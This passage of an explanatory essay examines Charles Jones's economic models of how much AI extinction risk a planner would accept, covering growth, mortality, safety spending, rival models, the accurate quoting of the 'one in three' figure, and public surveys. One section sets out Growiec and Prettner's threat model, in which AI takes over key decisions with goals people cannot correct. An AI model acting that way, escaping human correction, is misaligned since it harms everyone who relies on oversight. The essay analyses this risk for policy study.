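5. If AI made consumption infinite at once, there would be no shortfall and W would be 350. The break-even risk would be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

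The break-even risk is so low because, as the second step shows, ordinary growth of 2% a year already delivers 325 of the 350 points available. A society that refuses AI still gets rich, only later, so the planner would be risking extinction to get rich sooner. If consumption stayed at today's level without AI, W would be only 300 and the break-even risk would be 12%.

The table gives the break-even risks for Jones's cases. The row for a curvature of 1.3 is not in his paper but follows from the formula above.

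| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.3 (calculated) | 15% | 27% | 38% | 46% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The figures in the first column roughly match those from the simple model, though at a curvature of 1.3 the richer model gives 15% and the simple model gives 11%.

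Infinite consumption is the extreme form of a singularity, in which AI causes runaway growth. It makes little difference to a planner with a curvature of 2 or 3, because 10% growth already brings most of the possible gain in utility. Close to log utility, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the break-even risk from 35% to 93%. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2024), Jones said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That matches his results for high curvature but not for log utility.

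Slower growth lowers the break-even risk less here than in the simple model. If AI brought growth of 4.5% a year, in the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, the break-even risk would be 15% under log utility and 2.9% with a curvature of 2. It stays above zero as long as AI growth exceeds 2%, because any improvement is worth some one-time risk. In the simple model the risk recurs every year, so slow growth may not be worth even the first year of it. A planner might therefore still accept a one-time risk at a growth rate for which the simple model gives zero.

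### Why longer lives raise the tolerated risk

When people quote Jones, they most often leave out the result in the last two columns of the table. AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, that raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%. In the interview with Stanford GSB, Jones called this a "surprise".

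Extra consumption can only raise the value of each year of life towards the ceiling, while a lower death rate adds years that count in full however rich people already are. In the calculation above, lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A future spent entirely at the ceiling is then worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting the shortfall of 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7 gives a W of 458, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both change the chance that a person is alive.

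Raising the curvature further cannot undo this. Even if the planner places no value on extra consumption, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5% increases the value of the future by a third, which alone justifies a risk of 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%. Every entry in the last two columns is this 25% plus an amount for the extra consumption.

The popular caveat that high risks are tolerable "only under log utility" is right for AI that only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, a planner with a curvature of 3 tolerates an extinction risk of more than one in four. Log utility also doesn't guarantee a high figure, since the tolerable risk in the simple model is zero under log utility when the yearly risk is 2%.

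The mortality result does not depend on concern for future generations. Only the difference between ρ and b enters the formula, so a planner who has a 1% discount rate and ignores everyone not yet born gets the same 29%. The calculation is also the same for a selfish person whose remaining life expectancy could rise from 100 years to 200.

This result requires a large medical advance, and Jones offers no evidence that AI would halve the death rate. He argues that AI capable of raising growth to 10% would surely produce medical innovations too, citing protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images. His argument makes some improvement plausible but gives little indication of its size. The model also assumes that the death rate falls on the day society adopts AI, with no delay for trials or for treatments to reach patients.

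Even a smaller fall in the death rate, to 0.9% (a life expectancy of 111 years), would raise the break-even risk for a curvature of 2 from 4.9% to 9.7%. The break-even risk also depends on what would happen without AI. Jones lets consumption grow without AI but holds the death rate at 1% forever, so all future progress in medicine counts as a benefit of AI. If the death rate without AI were instead 0.75% from the start, to represent what ordinary research would eventually achieve, the 29% would fall to 18%.

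### Giving the future more weight

Lower discounting makes extinction worse because the lost future counts for more. When AI brings only consumption, this reduces the break-even risk. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which is negative because births increase the total faster than discounting shrinks it. For infinite consumption, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a curvature of 3. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the break-even risk also approaches zero. This matches the intuition of people who put great weight on the distant future, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite wealth improves each year of it by only a limited amount.

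If AI also halves the death rate, the effect of low discounting reverses, and the break-even risk rises to 91% for curvatures of both 2 and 3. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% (−0.45% + 1%) to 0.05% (−0.45% + 0.5%). A constant stream of utility is worth 11 times as much at the lower rate, so the planner would accept up to a 10-in-11 risk of extinction to get it. Jones reports very similar results for growth of 10%.

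This 91% is the number in the paper most sensitive to the assumptions. It uses a ρ − b of −0.45%, close to the −0.5% at which the future with AI becomes infinitely valuable and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. With ρ − b at zero, which still weights the future far more heavily than the baseline does, the break-even risk for a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption is 52%.

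The formula also holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and part of the gain comes from the extra people. To check whether this drives the result, Jones considers a world where the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed span, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the long-run population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 50%. That is much lower than 91% but still very high, and it again depends on counting a larger population as a proportionally better world.

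## What the model leaves out and what other models find

Jones's planner can use AI or refuse it, but cannot pay to make it safer. Jones studied that option in his 2025 paper on safety spending. He first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but then found a useful comparison in Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

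The comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and Jones writes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, he and two co-authors calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves from a disease they could see around them, whereas society would be paying for research into a danger that may not exist.

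### Paying to make AI safer

Jones's other argument starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That sum is a one-time payment covering all the years a person has left. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 6–12% of income a year, with GDP per person at about $85,000.

That is the most it could be worth paying to remove the entire risk. To work out how much to spend, Jones also has to assume how much safety the money buys. In his baseline, AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

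remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

The curvature is 2, and the person choosing cares only about their own life. The table gives Jones's results for the baseline and several changes to it.

| Case | Optimal spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
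| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2%. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low or the money did little to reduce it. In his January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that investing at least 1% "is optimal" in most scenarios, but by March he had softened this to "can be justified".

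The percentages in the table look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be mismatched units. Jones sets a decade's income equal to 1 but enters the value of a life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption; in decades it would be 18. With matching units, 15.8% is the best amount to spend for a 10% risk, and the best amount for a 1% risk is zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

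The step from $10 million to $100,000 doesn't depend on this part of the model, and it gives a simple test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, say from 1% to just over 0.9%. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only 0.03 points. But that assumption is a guess, and the first few billion dollars of safety research might achieve far more than the formula implies. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact number but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, but only if research is more effective than his baseline assumes.

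These results are consistent with the one-third figure. In the earlier paper, refusing the risk means giving up the boom. The spending paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so the only choice is how much to spend on improving the chance of survival. Someone can think a gamble is worth taking and still pay to improve the odds. For example, the log-utility planner who accepts a 33% risk for a 55-fold rise in consumption would, by the same equations, give up about 14% of all later consumption to lower the risk by one percentage point.

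### When AI takes control

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner should tolerate and also how much it should pay to avoid the risk. Their tolerated risks are far lower than Jones's. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and they divide the path to disaster into four steps:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p1.
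- It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p2.
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing, with probability p3.
- If its goals are good at first, people may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change or side effects build up. This has probability p4.

Either of the last two problems leads to extinction or to a permanent loss of human control, so

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

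If every step has a 50% chance, the total is 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer no forecast of their own.

They tie growth to danger even more tightly than Jones does. In their view, explosive growth requires AI to take over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the machines back. In their baseline, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 30% with one. A reader who thinks people could stay in charge of a fast-growing economy would reject this part of the model.

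The table below gives the break-even risk at different levels of curvature, assuming that misaligned AI would kill everyone at once and that the discount rate is 3%. The last column recalculates the second column using Jones's value for a year of life.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 30% growth | 30% growth, a year of life worth 6 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 20% | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% | 16% |
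| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, so their main estimate of the break-even risk is 0.28%. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but that is an error, since the results table and the closing discussion both give 0.28%. At a curvature of 2, the break-even risk is below one in 100,000 in 14 of the 20 combinations of growth and discount rates they tried, and the highest is about one in 75,000.

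Jones's richer model gives a tolerable risk of 4.9% at the same curvature, thousands of times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from how much a year of life is worth. Faster growth can't explain the gap, because it raises the tolerated risk, and the discount rate can't explain it either.

Jones chooses the constant in his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure everything in multiples of that minimum. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. If the unit is a dollar, a person could survive on one dollar a year.

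With a curvature of 2, utility in their model is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption in those units. Utility cannot exceed 1, and people today are at 0.99998. Even infinite wealth could add only one part in 47,000, so hardly any risk is worth taking. A year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or close to $2 billion for an average American. With a curvature of 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million. Jones's figure of $250,000 comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and no evidence of that kind supports the larger figures.

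Their choice has the advantage that everyone who consumes more than the minimum has a life worth living, whereas Jones's formula with a curvature of 2 gives a negative score to billions of poor people. A formula with only one adjustable constant cannot both fit the value Americans place on their lives and treat the lives of the poor as worth living. But the last column of the table is a fairer guide to how curvature alone affects the tolerated risk. The risk there falls from 59% to 8%, which is steep but far less than a fall to one in 100,000.

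#### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner also let extinction arrive after a delay, which Jones's one-time risk rules out. In their baseline, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. These dates mostly reflect the discount rate. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of the future, the same fraction as the break-even risk. A planner who did not discount at all would not accept certain extinction at any date.

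If the risk instead grows with the economy, the planner tolerates very little of it. In one version, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards an upper limit. The planner accepts AI only if that limit is below 0.009% a year with a curvature of 1.5, or below 1.7% a year with log utility. In another version, the risk rises without limit, and the planner almost never accepts AI with a curvature of 1.5 or 2.

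#### How much consumption to give up

Growiec and Prettner use log utility to calculate willingness to pay. They regard it as the cautious choice because higher curvature makes the planner give up almost everything. Under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

This sacrifice would be very harsh at first, since people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume now. But consumption in this scenario grows at 30% a year, so it would return to today's level in about seven years. In effect, the planner is willing to delay the boom by seven years. The figure can't simply be applied to an economy that grows at 2%, where the same sacrifice would set people back by a century.

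Growiec and Prettner overstate the point when they add that even at the very low p(doom) of Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption. Their calculation uses a 1% chance of misaligned goals and a 1% chance of goals that people cannot correct. The total risk is therefore about 2%, which is about 200 times LeCun's figure of below 0.01%. They reach his figure only by also assuming that a takeover is very unlikely.

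### Growth without AI, and a larger population

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing as soon as people stop using AI. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Tom Houlden (2024) instead let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spread the risk over time. With close to log utility and Jones's other inputs, these changes cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The starting figure is 37 years instead of Jones's 40 because Houlden used a curvature of 1.01.

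Ordinary growth matters in two ways. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and survivors have more to lose because their lives will keep improving anyway. With log utility, the planner should stop when

u(c) + 0.02/ρ = 0.08/0.01 = 8

where ρ is the discount rate. At 5%, which reproduces Houlden's result, utility has to rise from 6 to 7.6, and that takes 16 years. At 2% it takes ten years, and the total risk is 9.5%. At 1% the planner never starts. So the one-third figure depends on the assumption that refusing AI means no growth ever again. Without that assumption, a planner who cares about the distant future may tolerate nothing, even with log utility.

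Houlden warned readers not to take his own numbers too literally. He also passed on a point from the economist Philip Trammell that works in the opposite direction. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, so new products may raise the ceiling on how good life can be, which Jones holds fixed. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 with a curvature of 2, the break-even risk in Jones's richer model would rise from 4.9% to 17%. Nobody has evidence of how far the ceiling might move, and this seriously weakens any claim that high curvature settles the matter.

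Jones lets AI lower the death rate but keeps the birth rate fixed. The blogger harsimony (2024) found this odd in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, since AI that doubles the lifespan could surely affect births too, and digital minds might count as people. Harsimony assumed that AI makes consumption infinite and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, then tried different ways of valuing a larger population.

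| How the planner values population | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model, with the death rate halved | 30% |
| Each extra person counts in full | 52% |
| Each doubling of population counts equally | 36% |
| The value of extra people falls faster still | 8% |

When every extra person counts in full, the tolerated risk rises with population growth until the planner would accept almost certain extinction because so many people might live if humanity survived. Harsimony considered this a fault and added the last two rows to correct it.

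The 36% is hard to interpret because harsimony set today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today contribute nothing to the score at the start. Such rescaling is usually harmless, but not when extinction also has a fixed score of zero. harsimony got the 8% by using today's actual population, and found that the answer then hardly depends on population growth. The 8% is close to the 7.1% that Jones gets for infinite consumption alone with a curvature of 2. Most of the gap between 8% and 52% therefore comes from a disagreement about whether creating more people makes the world better, which economics can't resolve.

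### Waiting until AI is safer

The model compares taking the gamble now with refusing it forever, and leaves out the option of waiting. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, while a society that waits can still adopt the technology later.

A risk can pass the break-even test and still not be worth taking yet, as an example with Jones's richer model shows. Suppose AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry an 8% risk of extinction, and ten years of research would reveal which. With a curvature of 2, the average risk of 4% is below the break-even risk of 4.9%, so the planner prefers adopting AI now to never adopting it. But waiting ten years, and then adopting AI only if it is safe, is better still. On the scale where a future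 without AI is worth 325, adopting now is worth 328 and waiting is worth 331.

Waiting also delays the benefits of AI. Houlden estimated the effect of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI brings growth of 30% a year. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. Its effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. He also calculated the ideal length of pause, and found lengths such as 5 and 13 years in some cases and no pause in others. In August 2025 he added a correction to the post, explaining that the code behind those lengths had a mistake and that a corrected version made further pauses worthwhile, so the original table is too unreliable to quote.

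Both Jones and Houlden treat a world without AI as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this assumption. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, a society that stands still runs the same risk every year and will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster progress could bring protective technologies sooner. It would also make people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. In the 2024 version, they also said that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage.

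Their argument concerns technology in general, and the part about richer societies depends on governments choosing good safety policies. It doesn't show that any particular system is worth a large one-time risk. The break-even risk does rise somewhat if AI would remove other dangers. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, it rises from 4.9% to 9.6% if AI would end a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% from other causes. If the other risks come to only 0.01% a year, it rises to 5.4%. Growiec and Prettner's rough figures for natural, nuclear and biological risks are nearer the lower rate. They also point out that AI could make those risks worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

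Harsimony raised another problem with timing. Society may face the choice more than once, because each new generation of AI could carry its own extinction risk. A society that accepted a 30% risk at five successive turning points would have only a 17% chance of surviving them all.

### Who decides, and who gains

No real decision-maker acts for everyone, as the model's social planner does. Harsimony called the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks. Jones told Gilson that competition creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, so it might as well be in front. A company in that position may take a risk that its own managers think is too high,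 so companies' decisions to go ahead are poor evidence that the risk is tolerable.

In the simple model, the planner also assumes that everyone shares the gains, so every survivor's consumption rises 55-fold. Suppose instead that the average still rises 55-fold but a tenth of the population receives the entire increase. With log utility, the planner's break-even risk drops from 40% to 9.5%, because most of the money goes to people who already have far more than they need. Each person in that tenth would accept a risk of up to 51%, while everyone else would refuse any risk because they gain nothing.

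Redistribution could restore the 40%, but only if people trusted that it would happen. Even AI that cares about human welfare would have to follow some rule for weighing one person's gains against another's. Growiec and Prettner show that reasonable-sounding rules lead to very different worlds. One favours an enormous population with lives barely worth living, another favours a small population, and a third gives everyone exactly the same.

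Adding up gains and losses also ignores consent. If every person had a veto, the tolerated risk would be the most that the most reluctant person would accept, which is zero if anyone expects to gain nothing. That rule is too strict for ordinary life, since governments allow air travel and power stations without asking everyone who might die in an accident. But those risks are small and most people share in the benefits, and governments impose nothing close to a one-in-three chance of death in this way. If AI would have cured fatal diseases, refusing it also causes deaths that the victims did not agree to. The consent argument is therefore stronger against AI that mainly makes some people richer than against AI that saves lives.

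### Whether extinction is worse than everyone's separate deaths

Jones's planner treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, though Jones accepts that many people feel otherwise. Readers can use his equations to calculate how much adopting their view would lower the tolerated risk.

Let k be how many times worse extinction is than the loss the planner already counts, with the extra loss measured against the value of a future without AI. The break-even risk becomes

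δ* = (W(with AI) − W(without AI)) / (W(with AI) + (k − 1) × W(without AI))

When k is 1, this is Jones's own formula. The table applies it to three of his cases, all with 10% growth.

| How bad extinction is | Curvature 1.01 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as Jones assumes (k = 1) | 35% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice as bad | 21% | 2.5% | 17% |
| Ten times as bad | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |
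| A hundred times as bad | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

Once k is large, the break-even risk is roughly proportional to 1/k. This also holds in the cases with longer lives, where raising the curvature makes little difference. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as Jones assumes would reject a 5% risk even if AI doubled the human lifespan.

Markets and surveys of dangerous jobs can't reveal the right value of k, because they only measure how people feel about their own deaths. One reason to put k above 1 is that extinction would end every project, language and family line, which most people hope will outlast them. Another, from Growiec and Prettner, is that natural selection may have made people more averse to shared risks than to separate ones, because survivors can have more children when some people die, but nobody can make up for the death of everyone. But Jones's richer model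 already counts people who are not yet born, so raising k because of them would count them twice.

Growiec and Prettner suggest representing extra aversion to extinction as a higher discount rate. That works badly, because it makes the planner care less about the future that extinction would destroy. In their results for a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30%, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the tolerated risk from 0.08% to 0.28%, whereas stronger aversion to extinction should reduce it.

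The one-third figure is very sensitive to k. In the simple model with log utility, the first year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6%. If extinction is more than two-thirds worse than Jones assumes, the loss exceeds the gain from the start, and the planner never uses AI.

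## How to check or state a quoted figure

A reader who meets a percentage next to the word "extinction" can usually work out what it means by asking seven questions in order.

1. Is it a tolerated risk or an estimated risk? "Optimal", "worth" and "accept" suggest a tolerated risk, while "likely" and "odds" suggest an estimate. For an estimate, what matters is who made it and what period it covers, and the other questions mostly don't apply.
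2. Is it a yearly risk or a total? The one in three in Jones's simple model builds up over 40 years. Someone who mistook it for a yearly risk would give humanity less than a 2% chance of lasting a decade.
3. Is it the best choice or the break-even risk? One in three is the risk the planner chooses, and for the same gain it would bear 40%. Phrases such as "at most one in three" are therefore wrong.
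4. Which model and version does it come from? The number is often a clue. A figure of 35% points to the richer model near log utility, and 25–30% to the same model with the death rate halved. Other numbers are ambiguous. In Jones's paper, 50% is the most a planner would risk to double everyone's lifespan without discounting, but the simple model also gives 50% if the yearly risk is 0.5%.
5. What do the survivors gain? With log utility, the planner would risk at most 10% for a doubling of consumption, 28% for a tenfold rise and 40% for a 55-fold rise.
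6. What are the curvature, the growth rate, the yearly risk and the value of a year of life? For log utility in the simple model, the short formula 1 − exp(−(1 − vδ/g)) should reproduce the figure. If it doesn't, the writer may have combined two calculations. A break-even risk from the richer model needs no yearly risk.
7. Who is supposed to accept the risk: a planner, the public or the author? Jones has said he would never take such a chance himself. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones wrote that investing 5% of GDP a year in reducing catastrophic AI risk could be justified.

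### Which omissions matter most

A short quotation can't include every condition behind the one-in-three figure. The table ranks them by how much the total risk changes when one is varied and the others stay at the baseline.

| Condition | Alternative | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility (curvature of 1) | Curvature of 0.9 to 3 | Nearly 100% to 2% |
| Yearly risk of 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 50% to 0% |
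| AI growth of 10% a year | 15% to 4.5% | 45% to 0% |
| Extinction is no worse than everyone's separate deaths | Twice as bad | 0% |
| No growth without AI | 2% a year, with a discount rate of 5% to 1% | 14% to 0% |
| A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | 4 to 8 years | 45% to 18% |
| The planner chooses when to stop | It must take or refuse the 55-fold gain as a whole | Up to 40% |
| Population and discount rate | Any | 33% |

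The order depends partly on which alternatives seem reasonable, but there is another reason to put curvature first. With log utility, the tolerable risk could be zero or 60%, depending on the other assumptions, whereas a curvature of 2 keeps it below about 5.4%.

The yearly risk and the growth rate come next. A writer who gives the gain, the period and the total risk doesn't need to state either, because a careful reader can work them out. A 55-fold rise over 40 years implies growth of 10% a year, and a one-in-three risk over 40 years implies 1% a year. The reader still wouldn't know that Jones made up the 1%.

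The assumptions about how bad extinction is and what happens without AI can each reduce the figure to zero. They take too long to explain in a short quotation, so the words "in a simple model" have to be used instead.

The ranking is different for the richer model, which doesn't use the yearly risk. With a curvature of 2, the figure is either 4.9% or 29% depending on whether the death rate is halved, so readers need to know which assumption a quoted figure uses.

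### Why an exact quotation can still mislead

Jones's famous sentence includes the gain and the words "with log utility", but it begins with "In other words", and the 1% yearly risk is in the sentence before. Quoting only the famous sentence, even in full, therefore omits an input that, if doubled, would change the figure from one in three to zero.

The phrase "with log utility" is also little help to most readers. It stands for a strong claim about how much money improves life, but it sounds like a technical detail. A 55-fold rise would take an average American from spending $40,000 a year to $2.2 million, and the last doubling would have to add as much wellbeing as the first. Most people can judge that claim, and many will doubt it.

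"Optimal" causes a similar problem, because in ordinary English it sounds like advice.

The summary a few lines later, which Jones labels "Key Point 1", is better for direct quotation. It gives the one-in-three result for a yearly risk of 1%, then adds that at 2% "it is optimal to shut it down immediately even with log utility". The working paper's copyright notice allows quotations of up to two paragraphs with full credit, so both results can be quoted.

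### Repairing a bad sentence

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented sentence: "An economist says a 33% extinction risk is acceptable." It takes five changes to make it accurate.

1. The sentence presents the result of a calculation as a personal opinion. "In an economist's model, a 33% extinction risk is worth taking."
2. It doesn't mention any benefit, so the risk sounds like a fact about AI that people should put up with. "In an economist's model, a 33% extinction risk is worth taking to make people 55 times as rich."
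3. It needs the assumption about wellbeing, in ordinary words. "In an economist's model, a 33% extinction risk is worth taking to make people 55 times as rich, if every doubling of income adds the same wellbeing."
4. "33%" looks like a measurement. With the unrounded value of a year of life, the figure would be 31%, so "about one in three" is better.
5. "Worth taking" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the figure is one in three when the planner would bear 40%. For that, the sentence has to describe a choice and give the yearly risk.

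The figure can be stated this way: "In a model by the economist Charles I. Jones, the best choice is to accept about a one-in-three risk of extinction to make people 55 times as rich. This assumes that every doubling of income adds the same wellbeing and that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, a number Jones made up." This is long for a newspaper, and an editor will want to shorten it.

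### Wordings of 20, 50 and 100 words

The shortest version keeps the gain and the assumption about wellbeing:

> In Jones's model, if every doubling of income adds equal wellbeing, a 55-fold rise is worth a one-in-three extinction risk.

The statement leaves out the yearly risk, which is acceptable only because it uses the word "worth" and not "optimal". A planner with log utility would accept a 40% total risk for a 55-fold gain, whatever the yearly risk. The statement remains true as long as a year of life is worth no more than about 8 years of consumption. But readers won't learn that a 55-fold gain may not be available at a 40% risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the same gain would come with a total risk of 55%, and the planner would refuse it.

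With about 50 words, there is room for the yearly risk:

In a 2023 model by the economist Charles I. Jones, the optimal choice is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in income. The result assumes that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing and that the extinction risk from AI is 1% a year, a number chosen for illustration. If the risk is 2% a year, the optimal choice is not to use AI.

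This version shows how fragile the result is, and it is probably the best choice for a news story. It omits the 40 years and what happens if wellbeing rises more slowly with income.

About 100 words is enough to describe the calculation:

Charles I. Jones (2023) modelled how long an imagined planner would choose to use advanced AI, and did not estimate how dangerous AI is. In the model, AI raises income by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction, a number Jones called "completely made up". If each doubling of income adds the same wellbeing, the planner stops after 40 years, with income 55 times as high and a total extinction risk of one in three. If extra income loses value faster (a curvature of 2), the planner stops sooner and the total risk is 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the planner never uses AI.

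Even this version leaves out the value of a year of life, the assumption that the economy stops growing without AI, and the possibility that AI lengthens lives. A writer with room for one more sentence should mention longer lives, because they can raise the tolerated risk above 25% even when the value of extra income falls quickly as people get richer.

### Whether people would accept the risk

In 2024, Jones described what "people with log preferences" are willing to do. His statement is true by definition, because having log preferences means being willing to take gambles such as a one-in-three risk. The similar statement that "people would accept" this risk leaves out the qualification, so it is a claim about the public, which researchers can test by asking people.

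An Australian survey comes closest to testing it. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that half of the 933 people surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, is one of the survey's researchers, and the article argues for stricter regulation.

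Jones's planner would answer differently from the survey respondents. If life expectancy rose from 100 to 120 years, with no climate benefit or any other change, the richer model would give a break-even risk of about 9%, both near log utility and with a curvature of 2. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone, respondents may not have believed in the benefits, and they lost nothing by refusing a risk in a survey. Still, it does not support the idea that the public shares the planner's preferences.

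Noetel also reported that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction and AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, the planner in Jones's richer model would also choose the delay when the curvature is 2, but would go ahead at once near log utility. If AI also halved the death rate, the planner would narrowly prefer not to wait even with a curvature of 2, so the answer depends on what benefits people expect from AI.

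In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This demand for safety involved no trade-off, so it is weak evidence of what people would give up to get it. The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title compares aviation, which kills about 150 people a year, with a death toll from AI based on expert forecasts, which works out at about 600,000 a year. Expressing a possible catastrophe as a steady annual toll treats it as equivalent to a smaller number of certain deaths, as Jones's planner does.

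American polls mostly ask about the pace of development, without giving a probability:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.
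- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In a poll by a group that campaigns on AI risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

None of these results gives a tolerated risk, because "proven safe" could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a billion. They also don't show that the public demands zero risk, since many people prefer slower development to no development. To cite a tolerated risk, a writer would need the largest chance of extinction that people would accept in return for higher living standards, and none of these surveys asked for it.

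Some surveys ask how high the chance of human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. That threshold is easy to mistake for a tolerated risk. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and participants set the threshold higher. Someone can rank other problems above a 5% risk of extinction and still refuse to add to that risk for the sake of growth.

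The risks people accept in dangerous jobs don't support the one-in-three figure either. NASA limits the chance of killing the crew on a single mission to 1 in 270, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. One in three is 90 times NASA's limit, and astronauts volunteer knowing the danger.

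The simple model's only evidence about real choices is what people pay to avoid small risks of death, which is a poor guide to how they would respond to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction. The planner's answer could still be good for people who would vote against it, just as a vaccination programme can save lives in a town that opposes it. That would be a reason to persuade them, but it wouldn't show that they had agreed.

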